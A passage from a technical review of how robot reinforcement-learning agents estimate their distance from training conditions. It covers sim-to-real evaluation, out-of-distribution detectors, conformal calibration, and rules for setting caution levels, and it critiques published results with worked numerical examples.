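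A simulator can rank policies correctly and still be far off on their success rates. Suppose three policies succeed in 90, 60 and 30 percent of real trials, and the simulator predicts 45, 30 and 15 percent. Both correlations are 1 and the rank violation is 0, but every prediction is half the true value. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) accordingly claims only that a policy that performs much better in its simulator is likely to perform better in reality. Correlation can also be a poor guide to ranking. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that Pearson correlation becomes unstable when the policies have similar real success rates.

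These studies are also limited to ranking policies within one target, which helps an engineer choose which to deploy. But an agent deciding how cautious to be needs to know how much one policy loses in different targets.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, came closer to this. It uses a video model as the simulator and checks it against more than 1,600 real trials. For a single policy, it compared four kinds of change. The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success most, followed by new backgrounds, and that added distractors would reduce it least. The Pearson correlation was 0.86, but the predicted success rates were again too low.

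Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, treat the error in success rate separately from rank violation. They also propose estimating the probability that real success exceeds a chosen threshold, given the simulated result. This probability would be the most useful for deciding how cautious to be, but they leave measuring it to future experiments.

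### A worst-case estimate

In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) predict rankings pessimistically. They record how often a policy visits each state in simulation, then find the distribution over those states that gives the lowest average reward within a divergence k of the original. Like CARL (Reward), their method gives bad outcomes more weight.

They tested it on locomotion policies for a humanoid robot. For 13 policies stepping in place, the ordinary simulated reward had a Spearman correlation below 0.25 with real performance, while the worst-case estimate reached 0.55 at the best value of k. For five policies on uneven, slippery ground, judged by stability, the correlation was −0.3 with the ordinary simulated reward. With the worst-case estimate, it was 0.3 without simulated disturbances and as much as 0.9 with them.

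This evidence is encouraging but weak. With five policies, a random order would reach 0.3 about a third of the time. The highest figures also come from the most favourable values of k, and Khor and Weng give no rule for choosing k in advance.

The worst-case estimate can rank policies less accurately than the simulator does, although they claim to prove otherwise. Suppose the simulator is perfect, policy A earns 100 in 70 percent of states and 10 in the rest, and policy B always earns 60. The simulator correctly ranks A first, by 73 to 60. With k = 2.5, the value that worked best for the 13 policies, the worst-case estimate puts all the probability on the states where A earns 10 and ranks B first, by 60 to 10. They show that the worst-case estimate has a smaller upper limit on its error, and wrongly conclude that the error itself is smaller.

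### Estimating the level as well as the order

To correct the level of a simulator's predictions, one needs real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, repeat some simulated trials on the real robot and use the average difference to correct the rest:

estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired trials.

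Suppose a policy succeeds in 60 percent of 1,000 simulated trials. If its success rate in the paired trials is 10 points higher in reality than in simulation, the estimated real success rate is 70 percent. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid for small samples.

With 60 paired trials and 700 additional simulations, the interval for one robot-arm policy was 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. The correlation between paired real and simulated results was 0.72 for this policy and 0.59 for another. Overall, the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 percent. When the second policy started only from the easier positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations gave no such reduction.

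Unlike the ranking studies, this gives an estimate of actual performance with a stated margin of error. But even in the successful cases, the simulator replaced only about a quarter of the real trials, so an agent would still need dozens of trials in the target environment to estimate its failure rate there precisely.

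## Calibrating and testing the estimate before use

Dozens of trials in the target environment would show how cautious an agent needs to be, but running that many is impractical. Scores that are easier to obtain don't directly show how much caution is needed. A normalised prediction error of 9 might correspond to a 5 percent loss of return in one task and an 80 percent loss in another. A designer can find out which loss to expect by scoring simulated environments whose distance from training is already known.

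### Fitting a map from score to distance

The procedure has six steps.

1. Reserve some simulated environments that the ensemble never trains on. Some should lie inside the training range and others well outside it.
2. Run the agent in each one many times, at the caution setting it will start with in the target. End each episode at the first catastrophe, as the target would.
3. Compute the score from as much data as the target will provide.
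4. Record each environment's distance in physical parameters, or measure how much return the agent loses there.
5. Fit a map from score to distance that never falls as the score rises.
6. Test the map on environments that differ from training in a way that the fit did not include.

The amount of data matters because scores from short samples vary more. Suppose the prediction errors in familiar environments are normally distributed, with an average normalised error of 1. The average over 20 independent transitions then stays below 1.57 in 95 percent of cases, so a limit of 1.57 gives false alarms 5 percent of the time. A single transition exceeds 1.57 in 21 percent of cases, so an agent that applied the same limit to its first transition would raise about four times as many false alarms as intended.

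For step 4, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, suggest comparing each shifted run with an unshifted run that uses the same random seed. In a deterministic simulator the two runs are identical until the shift occurs, so the shift causes any later difference in return. Pairing also reduces the number of runs needed for the same precision, to a fifth as many if paired returns have a correlation of 0.8. Fujimoto and colleagues track the loss from one episode to the next, which would suit CARL because its losses should shrink as it refits its models. The first episode's loss is the one to calibrate against, because the agent knows least then.

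Step 5 is usually done with isotonic regression, which sorts the environments by score. Wherever a higher score goes with a smaller distance, it replaces both distances with their average, and it repeats this until no reversals remain.

A map like this is only useful if larger changes have larger effects. In their study of the ACTI detector, Mittag and colleagues checked this with isotonic regression before testing any detector. They rejected 15 of 54 combinations of environment and fault, four of them because a more severe setting eventually had less effect. All four involved delayed observations, perhaps because a body that moves in cycles looks much the same one full cycle later.

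### A cart-pole example

Suppose a designer can simulate poles of length 0.4 to 2.5 but trains the ensemble only on lengths up to 0.8. The designer can then calibrate on the longer poles and a few separate environments inside the training range. The scores below are the first-push errors from the earlier table of pole lengths, and the losses are made up for illustration.

| Length | Score | Return lost | Loss after isotonic regression |
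|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 2% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 4.4 | 15% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 3% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 9.3 | 60% | 60% |
| 2.0 | 12.4 | 80% | 80% |
| 2.5 | 14.5 | 90% | 90% |

The pole of length 0.4 scores higher than the pole of length 1.0 but loses less return, so both get an estimated loss of 9 percent, the average of 3 and 15 percent. For a target that scores 7, linear interpolation between the neighbouring rows gives an estimated loss of 34 percent. The gap between those rows is wide, so the designer should add a few poles with lengths between 1.0 and 1.5.

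For the final test, the designer makes the cart's rail sticky, so that friction absorbs 40 percent of each push. Friction was fixed during training, so its distance can't be measured in widths of the training range, and this example uses lost return instead. A pole of length 0.4 on the sticky rail responds to a push exactly like a pole of length 0.67 on a smooth one. This setup scores 0.4, and the map predicts a loss of less than 1 percent. But the pole still falls as fast as any in training, and the agent has 40 percent less force to catch it. If the agent loses half its return, the estimate is too low by almost 50 percentage points, which is the dangerous direction.

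Adding the cart's speed to the score would expose the friction. The cart accelerates equally fast with any length of pole, so the ensemble can predict its speed precisely, and a 40 percent shortfall would produce a huge error. But none of the calibration poles produced an error that large, so the map was never fitted to convert one into a loss. The agent could treat any score beyond the calibrated range as the worst case. Or the designer could include sticky rails in the fit and test the map on another kind of change, such as a weak motor.

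### OOD-RL-Bench

Most published tests of detectors don't complete this procedure, but they show which scores are worth calibrating. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that must land gently by firing one of three engines, or none, at each step. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes from a policy that had already mastered the task. For each of nine faults, they then recorded 20 episodes of up to 500 steps. The fault began at step 166, leaving at most 334 steps to detect it.

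Their main measure is AUROC, the chance that a step with the fault scores higher than a normal one. Suppose three faulty steps score 3, 5 and 9, and three normal steps score 1, 2 and 4. The faulty step scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

The table averages each detector's results over the nine faults. The fourth column gives the share of normal steps that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of faulty steps.

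| Detector | What raises the score | AUROC | Normal steps flagged | Steps until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | error of the best sampled prediction | 0.874 | 38% | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | unusual averages, trends and similar statistics over recent steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | states that were rare in normal episodes | 0.730 | 61% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | spread of the networks' predictions | 0.720 | 64% | 131.6 |
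| Autoencoder | error in compressing and rebuilding the input | 0.705 | 67% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | distance from the normal average, scaled by the normal spread | 0.649 | 74% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | nearby trajectories separating quickly | 0.539 | 74% | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | accumulated deviation from the normal average | 0.495 | 81% | 145.5 |

PEDM has the highest average, but the best detector varies with the fault:

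| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Steps until its alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the observations | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Observed values randomly set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Observed values shuffled over time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Observations shifted and more spread out | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Observations delayed | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
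| Engine command stuck | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Every movement scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movement scaled up only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Movement scaled up gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

For the first five faults, the researchers altered the recorded observations after the flight. The other four acted during the flight and changed where the lander went. PEDM was the best detector for all three faults that scaled the lander's movement. These three faults are the most like a target environment with different dynamics.

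The fault that depends on the main engine has an effect only when that engine fires, but the benchmark counts every step after step 166 as faulty. If, for example, the engine fires on 30 percent of steps, a detector that caught all of those and guessed on the rest would reach an AUROC of only 0.65, so PEDM's 0.636 may be better than it looks. For a fault like this, the agent should average the score separately for each action.

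All of these results come from one policy in one simulated environment, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

### Scores that drift during an episode

Many detectors' scores rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong. If researchers compare scores from before and after a fault starts in the same episode, they will count this normal rise as detection.

Mittag and colleagues avoided this by pairing every faulty flight with a normal one that used the same random seed and comparing the two at the same step. They call this matched-time comparison, and all the AUROC figures in the tables use it. Lyapunov divergence had an AUROC of 0.901 when they compared later steps with earlier ones, but only 0.539 with matched times, which is barely better than guessing. PEDM's AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

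They confirmed the cause by taking flights with no fault and labelling every step from 166 on as faulty. Lyapunov divergence still scored 0.812, and PEDM about 0.68.

Drift in the score during an episode can also distort a calibrated distance. If the score normally rises over time, and the calibration episodes last 100 steps while the target episode lasts 400, the target will look further away than it is unless the designer subtracts the normal score at each time step.

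### A good ranking with a late alarm

PEDM ranked faulty steps above normal ones better than any other detector, but it was the slowest to raise an alarm, taking an average of 271.9 of the 334 steps. Mittag and colleagues counted an episode with no alarm as 334 steps. In the fault that depended on the main engine, PEDM averaged exactly 334 steps, so it gave no useful warning in any of the 20 episodes.

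The delay comes from the threshold, which was the highest score that PEDM gave to any held-out normal transition. Many faulty steps scored higher than their normal counterparts but stayed below that maximum. Under this rule, more calibration data also tend to make the alarm slower, because a larger sample usually has a higher maximum.

In the ACTI study, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores instead, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. That average covers only four of the nine faults and includes five environments besides LunarLander, so the threshold may not explain the whole improvement. If 5 percent of normal steps exceed this lower threshold, a normal episode of 500 steps contains about 25 false alarms. If these were independent, the first would come after 20 steps on average, so a delay of 12.5 steps is less impressive than it sounds.

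If an agent becomes more cautious after an alarm, the threshold needs to limit false alarms per episode rather than per step. The designer can record the highest 20-step average of the estimate in each normal episode and choose a threshold that only 5 percent of those maximums exceed.

### Why a good ranking is not a magnitude

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If one detector gives 10, 11 and 12 to poles increasingly far from training and another gives them 10, 100 and 1,000, their AUROC is the same. Once every faulty step scores above every normal one, AUROC is 1, its maximum, however far the target is from training.

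Mittag and colleagues came closest to testing magnitude when they varied how strongly one fault scaled the lander's movement:

| Movement multiplied by | PEDM's AUROC | Normal steps flagged when catching 95% of faulty ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.608 | 70% |
| 1.3 | 0.714 | 56% |
| 1.6 | 0.826 | 40% |
| 1.9 | 0.882 | 29% |
| 2.2 | 0.927 | 17% |

The steady rise suggests that PEDM's score grows with the size of the change, which is encouraging. DEEDEE, by contrast, detected severe changes no better than minor ones. But each row compares faulty steps with normal ones, while an agent estimating distance has to distinguish between different sizes of change.

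A rough calculation shows how much harder that is. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread at every severity, the AUROCs imply that multiplying movement by 1.6 raises the average score by 1.33 standard deviations, and multiplying it by 1.9 raises it by 1.68. A single step from the more severe case would then score higher than one from the less severe case only about 60 percent of the time. Averaging over 20 independent steps would raise this to about 86 percent.

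A single score also can't distinguish between kinds of change. According to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), many detectors implicitly rely on scores having a single peak and tailing off from it. This is adequate for a yes-or-no decision but poorly suited to shifts of several kinds. The sticky rail, for example, gave the same score as a slightly longer pole but caused a much larger loss. Keeping separate scores for the pole and the cart, and fitting the map to both, would preserve the difference.

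### Conformal calibration

Conformal methods turn a score into a statement with a known error rate, without assuming that scores follow any particular distribution. Suppose the designer has scored n calibration environments. The target's p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the target's) / (n + 1).

If the target is another environment of the same kind, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Flagging targets with p at or below 5 percent therefore raises a false alarm for at most 5 percent of such targets.

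According to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), a p-value computed from n calibration points can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 19 calibration environments, the minimum is 1/20, so 5 percent is the strictest usable error level. A level of 1 percent requires at least 99 environments. Recording more transitions in each environment doesn't lower the minimum, because a thousand transitions from one pole still count as one environment.

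In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) apply a conformal method to single transitions. They train five networks to reconstruct the next state from the current one and record the networks' errors in the training environment. Their detector flags a transition if all five networks' errors on it reach a threshold taken from those recorded errors. They say this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ.

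To guarantee a detection rate of 95 percent, the algorithm from Prashant and colleagues sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of the training errors, so 95 percent of familiar errors lie above it. Even though all five errors must reach the threshold before a transition is flagged, the detector will flag at least 75 percent of familiar transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high rate of false alarms, and they use several networks to reduce it. The guarantee also depends on unfamiliar transitions producing errors at least as large as familiar ones, which data from the training environment cannot establish. A threshold at the 95th percentile would be more practical because it would limit false alarms to about 5 percent, although it would not guarantee any detection rate.

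Their experiments don't test the guarantee, because the reported metric is AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. In cart-pole, they trained with a pole of length 0.5 and then drew physical parameters at random, including pole lengths from 0.1 to 5. Their detector's AUROC for these changes was 0.737, compared with 0.647 for PEDM. They don't break the results down by the size of the change, so the results can't be used to calibrate a distance.

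### Putting a limit on the loss

Conformal methods can also add a margin of error to a calibrated estimate. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends them to data from several environments. To use the idea here, a designer would fit the map on some environments, use it to predict the loss in 19 others, and record how far each prediction falls below the true loss. If the largest shortfall is 20 percentage points and the map predicts a 30 percent loss in the target, there is at least a 95 percent probability that the true loss is at most 50 percent.

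Splitting the environments this way leaves fewer for fitting the map. Duchi and colleagues also offer a version that refits the model without each environment in turn and measures its errors on the one left out. In their tests on brain-chemistry and species data, this version usually gave narrower limits when there were few environments.

The first observations from the target can narrow the limits further. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, use half of these observations to adjust the prediction to the new environment and the rest to help calibrate it. Their guarantee requires observations within each environment to be independent, but successive transitions in an episode are not, so an agent would need to use summaries of separate episodes.

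All of these guarantees assume that the calibration environments and the target are exchangeable, meaning that the target is no more likely than any of the others to be the unusual one. That assumption may not hold here, since the reason to estimate the target's distance from training is that the target may be unusual. If all 19 calibration environments have smooth rails and the target has a sticky one, the 95 percent figure doesn't apply.

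This problem affects the p-value less than it affects the limit on the loss. A low p-value is evidence that the target is unlike the calibration environments, and the agent can respond by acting more cautiously. The limit on the loss is valid only if the target resembles those environments, so it is least reliable for unfamiliar targets, where the agent has the most need for it.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average over targets. Duchi and colleagues show that it cannot be extended to every individual environment. If one target in 20 has a sticky rail, the limit could be wrong for all of those targets and still be correct 95 percent of the time.

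### When detection can be learned at all

A more general question is whether an agent can learn to recognise unfamiliar data from familiar data alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study whether any algorithm can get as close as desired to the best possible detector, given enough familiar data. The algorithm has to succeed for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in some class.

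No algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar data for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, because the two may overlap. Even without overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that detectors built from fully connected neural networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite, which excludes continuous positions and speeds. They also find narrower conditions that make detection learnable, such as a limited set of familiar distributions that meet a compatibility condition. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

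Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more optimistic result by relaxing the requirement that the amount of data needed be known in advance. They require only that the algorithm eventually stop with a good detector. Ruling out overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data still doesn't guarantee that detection is learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar point lies farther than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The algorithm can then accept anything within τ of a recorded sample and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar point, and its false alarms become rarer as the recordings fill in the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum size, the amount of data needed can be fixed in advance.

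Physical changes rarely leave such a gap. A pole of length 0.81 behaves almost exactly like one of length 0.80, and with random noise, many of the same transitions can occur with both. A slight error in the distance estimate near the edge of the training range usually does little harm, because the longer pole is hardly any more difficult to balance. The error can matter when a small change has a sudden effect, as when a car becomes just too wide for a corner.

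Changes that the designer didn't foresee are a bigger problem. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector there is some unfamiliar distribution on which it does no better than random guessing. For example, a detector that looks only at the pole will miss a change that affects only the cart. According to *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025), detectors based on a network's learned features are guaranteed to fail if those features are independent of what makes data familiar.

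These results apply only partly when the designer has calibration environments, because the theorems assume that no examples of unfamiliar data are available. Examples of long poles are likely to help with other long poles but may not help with sticky rails. The best available check is to repeat the whole procedure, leaving out a different kind of change each time. Mittag and colleagues similarly recommend testing detectors on whole families of faults that the developers have not seen, since developers can tune a detector to a published list.

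This check also shows how little evidence there is about new kinds of change. A designer who can simulate changes in length, friction, gravity, motor strength and sensor delay has only five kinds to leave out, however many environments there are of each. A conformal argument could then support an error level no lower than 1/6, about 17 percent, for a sixth kind, and only if the sixth is no more unusual than the five the designer thought of.

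## Setting the level of caution from the estimate

A designer who has a calibrated estimate still has to turn it into settings such as γ and λ₂. The rule from the CARL course project does this in one step, with a heavier penalty λ₂ for nearby targets and a higher γ for distant ones. Whether the rule works well depends on how each setting affects returns and catastrophes at different distances, which few experiments have measured.

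### Eighteen runs with longer poles

CARL-blog tested different levels of caution in cart-pole. An agent pretrained on poles of length 0.4 to 0.8 adapted to poles of length 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, which exceed the longest training pole by 0.5, 1.75 and 3 times the width of the training range. At each length, CARL (Reward) was run with γ at 30, 50 and 70, and CARL (State) with λ₂ at 0.5, 1 and 2, once per setting. Episodes last up to 200 steps, and the highest possible return is about 200.

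| Pole length | CARL (Reward), best return | CARL (Reward), catastrophes | CARL (State), best return | CARL (State), catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | above 190 at every γ | in the first round at every γ, and in the second at 30 and 70 | above 190 at every λ₂ | none at λ₂ = 2, at most one otherwise |
| 1.5 | above 190 at γ = 70, much lower otherwise | in every round, except the last at γ = 70 | about 123 | in every round |
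| 2.0 | low, highest at γ = 70 | in every round | low, highest at λ₂ = 0.5 | in every round |

With the pole of length 1.0, CARL (State) was clearly safer than CARL (Reward). In the first round, the cart under CARL (Reward) with γ at 70 moved fast and ran off the rail, while the cart under CARL (State) with λ₂ at 2 moved slowly and stayed near the middle. With the longer poles, more caution prevented hardly any catastrophes. It succeeded only in the last round at length 1.5 with γ at 70.

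### Does the rule follow from the runs?

The three λ₂ runs at each length probably tested the same setting three times. Each vote for a catastrophe subtracts 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 points from a plan's score, depending on λ₂. A 25-step cart-pole plan can't earn much more than 25, so in all three runs return only breaks ties. λ₂ would have to fall below about 0.0025 for a vote to subtract less than a plan's whole return.

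The differences between the λ₂ runs are therefore most likely luck. They include the clean record at length 1.0 and the highest CARL (State) return at length 2.0, which are the main support for the λ₂ half of the rule. (The write-up also lists λ₂ = 0.5 among the most cautious versions, although it is the least cautious of the three.)

The evidence on γ is better, because γ does change how plans rank, and the return above 190 at length 1.5 is far higher than at any other setting. But that return comes from one run. If γ made no difference, the run at 70 would still have the highest return of the three at both longer lengths one time in nine. Zhang and colleagues averaged their main results over ten random seeds, and doing the same here would show whether the increase is real.

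The write-up also concludes that CARL (Reward) is safer than CARL (State) far from training, and describes this as consistent with the 2020 paper. But in that paper, CARL (State) did best in the driving and manipulation tests farthest from training.

Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. In cart-pole, letting the pole fall earns little reward, so a planner that avoids low returns also tends to avoid falls. In Duckietown, the agent loses reward for every step it spends away from the goal and gains 100 for arriving, so a tight turn can earn more than a wide one even though it is more dangerous. The better form of caution would then depend on how strongly low reward is correlated with failure, which a designer can check in the simulator without estimating any distance.

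Lowering λ₂ for a distant target is also odd, because this penalty weight expresses how bad a catastrophe is, and a crash is just as bad in an unfamiliar car. The argument for lowering it is that the catastrophe predictor becomes unreliable, which is equally a reason to distrust a plan that gets no votes, and lowering λ₂ does not make such a plan any safer.

Both studies found that caution stopped preventing catastrophes once the pole was long enough. Caution helps little near the training range, where the ordinary planner already does well, or very far from it, where every plan fails. Its value probably peaks somewhere in between, so a rule that keeps adding caution as distance grows will be wrong for the most distant environments.

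### Caution that follows unfamiliar states

In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) set the level of caution at every step instead of once per target. Their agent learns the distribution of returns for each action and rates the action by the average of the worst share α of that distribution. The average covers all outcomes when α = 1 and only the worst 30 percent when α = 0.3, as with γ at 70.

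Their method, ARA, chooses α by random network distillation:

1. A network f with random weights, which never change, turns each state into a list of numbers.
2. A second network g learns to reproduce f's output on the states that the agent visits.
3. The error u(s) = ‖f(s) − g(s)‖² is small in states the agent has visited often and large in rare ones. The agent divides it by its running average to keep it on a steady scale.
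4. The risk level is α = e^(−u).

ARA was tested on two simulated robots, a four-legged ant and a one-legged hopper, whose mass and friction varied by up to 20 percent from episode to episode. On the ant, ARA's final return was at least 14 percent higher than that of any agent with a fixed α. On the hopper, it only matched the best fixed level. On a two-legged walker crossing obstacles, ARA's final failure rate was 4 times lower than that of an agent with no caution and 7 times lower than that of agents with fixed caution, though agents at two of the fixed levels earned slightly higher returns. Each result is an average of five runs. In every test, the agent learned within one varied set of environments, so the results support adjusting caution as an agent learns but don't show how well ARA would handle a target outside that set.

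Schubert and colleagues also compared three ways of converting u into α:

| Error u | e^(−u) | Equivalent γ | 1 − u | 1 − u² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 39 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 86 | −1 | −3 |

On the ant with varying dynamics, the agent hardly improved after the first 200,000 steps when it used either of the other two conversions. A likely reason is that both reach zero at u = 1, which is a typical value once the agent has divided the error by its average, so they can't fall any further when the error is unusually large. Schubert and colleagues instead credit the exponential's sensitivity to small errors. That can't explain why it beat 1 − u, because e^(−u) is never smaller than 1 − u, so the linear version is at least as cautious everywhere.

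Dividing by a running average can let α drift back to its old level in a target environment, even if the agent has learned nothing about that environment. For example, if every state there has twice the usual error, the average gradually doubles too and cancels the increase. A designer can prevent this by fixing the average at the end of training.

A more serious weakness is that u depends only on the state. When a car begins to brake on a wet road, its position, speed and steering angle are all familiar, so α stays high. α drops only once the car has slid into an unusual state, which may be too late. For the same reason, detectors that used only states mostly missed changed dynamics in the cart-pole tests by Haider and colleagues. A frozen ensemble's prediction error would detect the change on the first hard stop.

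ARA also relies on dangerous states being rare in training, because agents learn to avoid them. CARL's agent can continue after a catastrophe in pretraining, so it may spend long periods with the pole hanging below the cart. That catastrophic state would then look familiar.

### Four winds and two robots

To argue that no fixed risk level suits every environment, Schubert and colleagues used a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into lava, while wind sometimes turns it. They computed the best values for a light south wind, which turns the agent 25 percent of the time. They then ran 100 episodes at each of several risk levels between 0 and 1, under that wind and three others.

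| Wind | Best α | Failures at best α | Average over all α | Failures at worst α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light south (training) | 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong south | 0.5 | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Light north | 0.1 | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Light east | 0.9 | 34% | 44% | 49% |

The grid can't show that the best level changed with the wind. The levels with the fewest failures were 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, which follow no pattern. (The text of the paper swaps the last two winds.) But every level tied at zero failures in the training wind, and the other differences are about as large as chance would produce. If ten levels were equally good and each failed 27 percent of the time, we would expect the lowest count among them to be about 20 failures in 100 episodes and the highest about 34. The observed range under the north wind was 22 to 33. The same calculation gives 36 to 52 for the east wind, where the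 observed range was 34 to 49.

The failure rates show how poorly distance can predict danger. Suppose each gust turns the agent to face the way the wind blows. Then at a typical state, the total variation distance from the training wind is 0.65 for the strong south wind and 0.25 for each of the two light winds from new directions. Yet the strong south wind caused by far the fewest failures of the three, so an agent that set its caution by this distance would be most careful in the safest of the new winds.

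The two robots are better evidence that equal distances can require different levels of caution. Both had the same 20 percent variation in mass and friction. On the ant, the most cautious fixed level, α = 0.25, did slightly better than α = 0.5, and α = 0.75 reached only about 60 percent of ARA's return. The order was reversed on the hopper. However, the ant's return didn't rise steadily with caution, since it did better with no caution at all than at α = 0.75.

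A cautious plan can also reduce one danger while increasing another. Zhang and colleagues noticed that CARL (State) kept the pole upright partly by using much more of the rail, which raised the risk of running off the end. A short rail would therefore call for less of this kind of caution, even with the same pole at the same distance from training.

### Adjusting caution while learning

*DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the agent revise its caution online. The paper first compares different schedules for a cart-pole agent learning from scratch. The best schedule raised α steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 and then lowered it back to 0.1, and it beat every fixed level tested. This supports starting cautiously and relaxing with experience, though the comparison covers only rewards on a single task.

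Their method replaces the schedule with a rule based on an ensemble of value networks. Let X(t) be the set of losses that the networks predict for an action at time t, and let ρ_α be the average of the worst share α of those predictions. The method picks the α for which

|ρ_α(X(t)) − ρ_α(X(t + 1))|,

added up over all past steps, is smallest. In other words, it looks for the level at which the agent's pessimistic judgement has been most stable.

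Stability is a strange goal when mistakes are costly. Suppose four networks predict losses of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and after a new observation they predict 10, 20, 30 and 80. The plain average rises by 10, from 25 to 35, while the worst quarter rises by 40, from 40 to 80. The rule therefore favours α = 1, which means no caution, just after the worst prediction has doubled. The method also starts at α = 1 and adds a random term that can only raise α, so it applies the least caution when the agent knows least, which is the reverse of the schedule that motivated it.

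The results for a simulated drone flying among obstacles reflect this. The table gives its success and collision rates in tests after training. TOP, an earlier method, chooses between preset levels of optimism based on how rewards have changed.

| Obstacle density | DRL-ORA | TOP | Fixed α = 1 | Fixed α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% success, 6% collision | 90%, 1% | 88%, 4% | 88%, 5% |
| 6 | 81%, 13% | 78%, 5% | 74%, 10% | 70%, 15% |
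| 12 | 64%, 28% | 60%, 26% | 52%, 25% | 48%, 32% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that DRL-ORA outperforms the other methods. It reaches the target more often than these three, but it also collides more often than both TOP and the agent with no caution at every density. At density 6, it succeeds three more times per hundred flights than TOP but collides eight more times. Pessimism about return does not reliably prevent a particular kind of accident. The more cautious fixed level, α = 0.5, led to more collisions than α = 1 at all three densities, much as CARL (Reward) dropped more balls than the planner with no caution.

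### Larger disturbances and larger uncertainty sets

The most direct evidence that the right amount of caution grows with the size of a change comes from *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which takes a different approach. The method fits a model to logged data, then trains a policy for the worst model within a given distance of the fitted one. That distance is the KL divergence averaged over the logged states and actions. The limit on it, the uncertainty radius, acts as the caution setting.

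Experiments on the simulated hopper compared radii of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. The tests added noise to the robot's movements, with a standard deviation of 5, 10 or 20 percent of each change in state. A small radius was enough at 5 percent noise, but at 20 percent a radius of 1 did poorly, and raising it to 20 or 50 restored performance.

This is one task, and random noise differs from a longer pole, whose effect is the same at every push. Chen and colleagues also chose the disturbance themselves, so they did not need to estimate it. In their main experiments, they kept the radius at 10 throughout. Their average score over nine tasks was 92.8 without noise and 93.4 with 5 percent noise, while the best ordinary method fell from 95.9 to 85.3. Any scheme for adapting caution has to beat this fixed, moderate level, which scored about three points lower than the best ordinary method in the familiar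 environment and about eight points higher in the noisy one.

A radius is convenient because it is already a distance, in the same units as the estimate. Averaging DARC's log ratio over training transitions and reversing its sign gives the same kind of KL, and a designer could set the radius to the upper end of that estimate. Setting it too high does moderate harm in theory. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on lost return that, with plenty of data, grows with the square root of the radius, so a radius four times too large doubles the bound. In practice, changing the radius means training a new policy, whereas CARL can change γ between steps.

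### What γ protects against

There is a way to read γ as a similar allowance for error. The average of the worst particles equals the lowest average that anyone could get by reweighting all the particles, if no particle may count for more than k times its normal weight, where

k = 1 / (1 − γ/100), or equivalently γ = 100 × (1 − 1/k).

Setting γ to 50 guards against a bad outcome being up to twice as likely as the ensemble predicts. At γ = 70 the factor is 3.3, and at γ = 90 it is 10. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) covers this connection between worst-case and risk-averse planning more generally.

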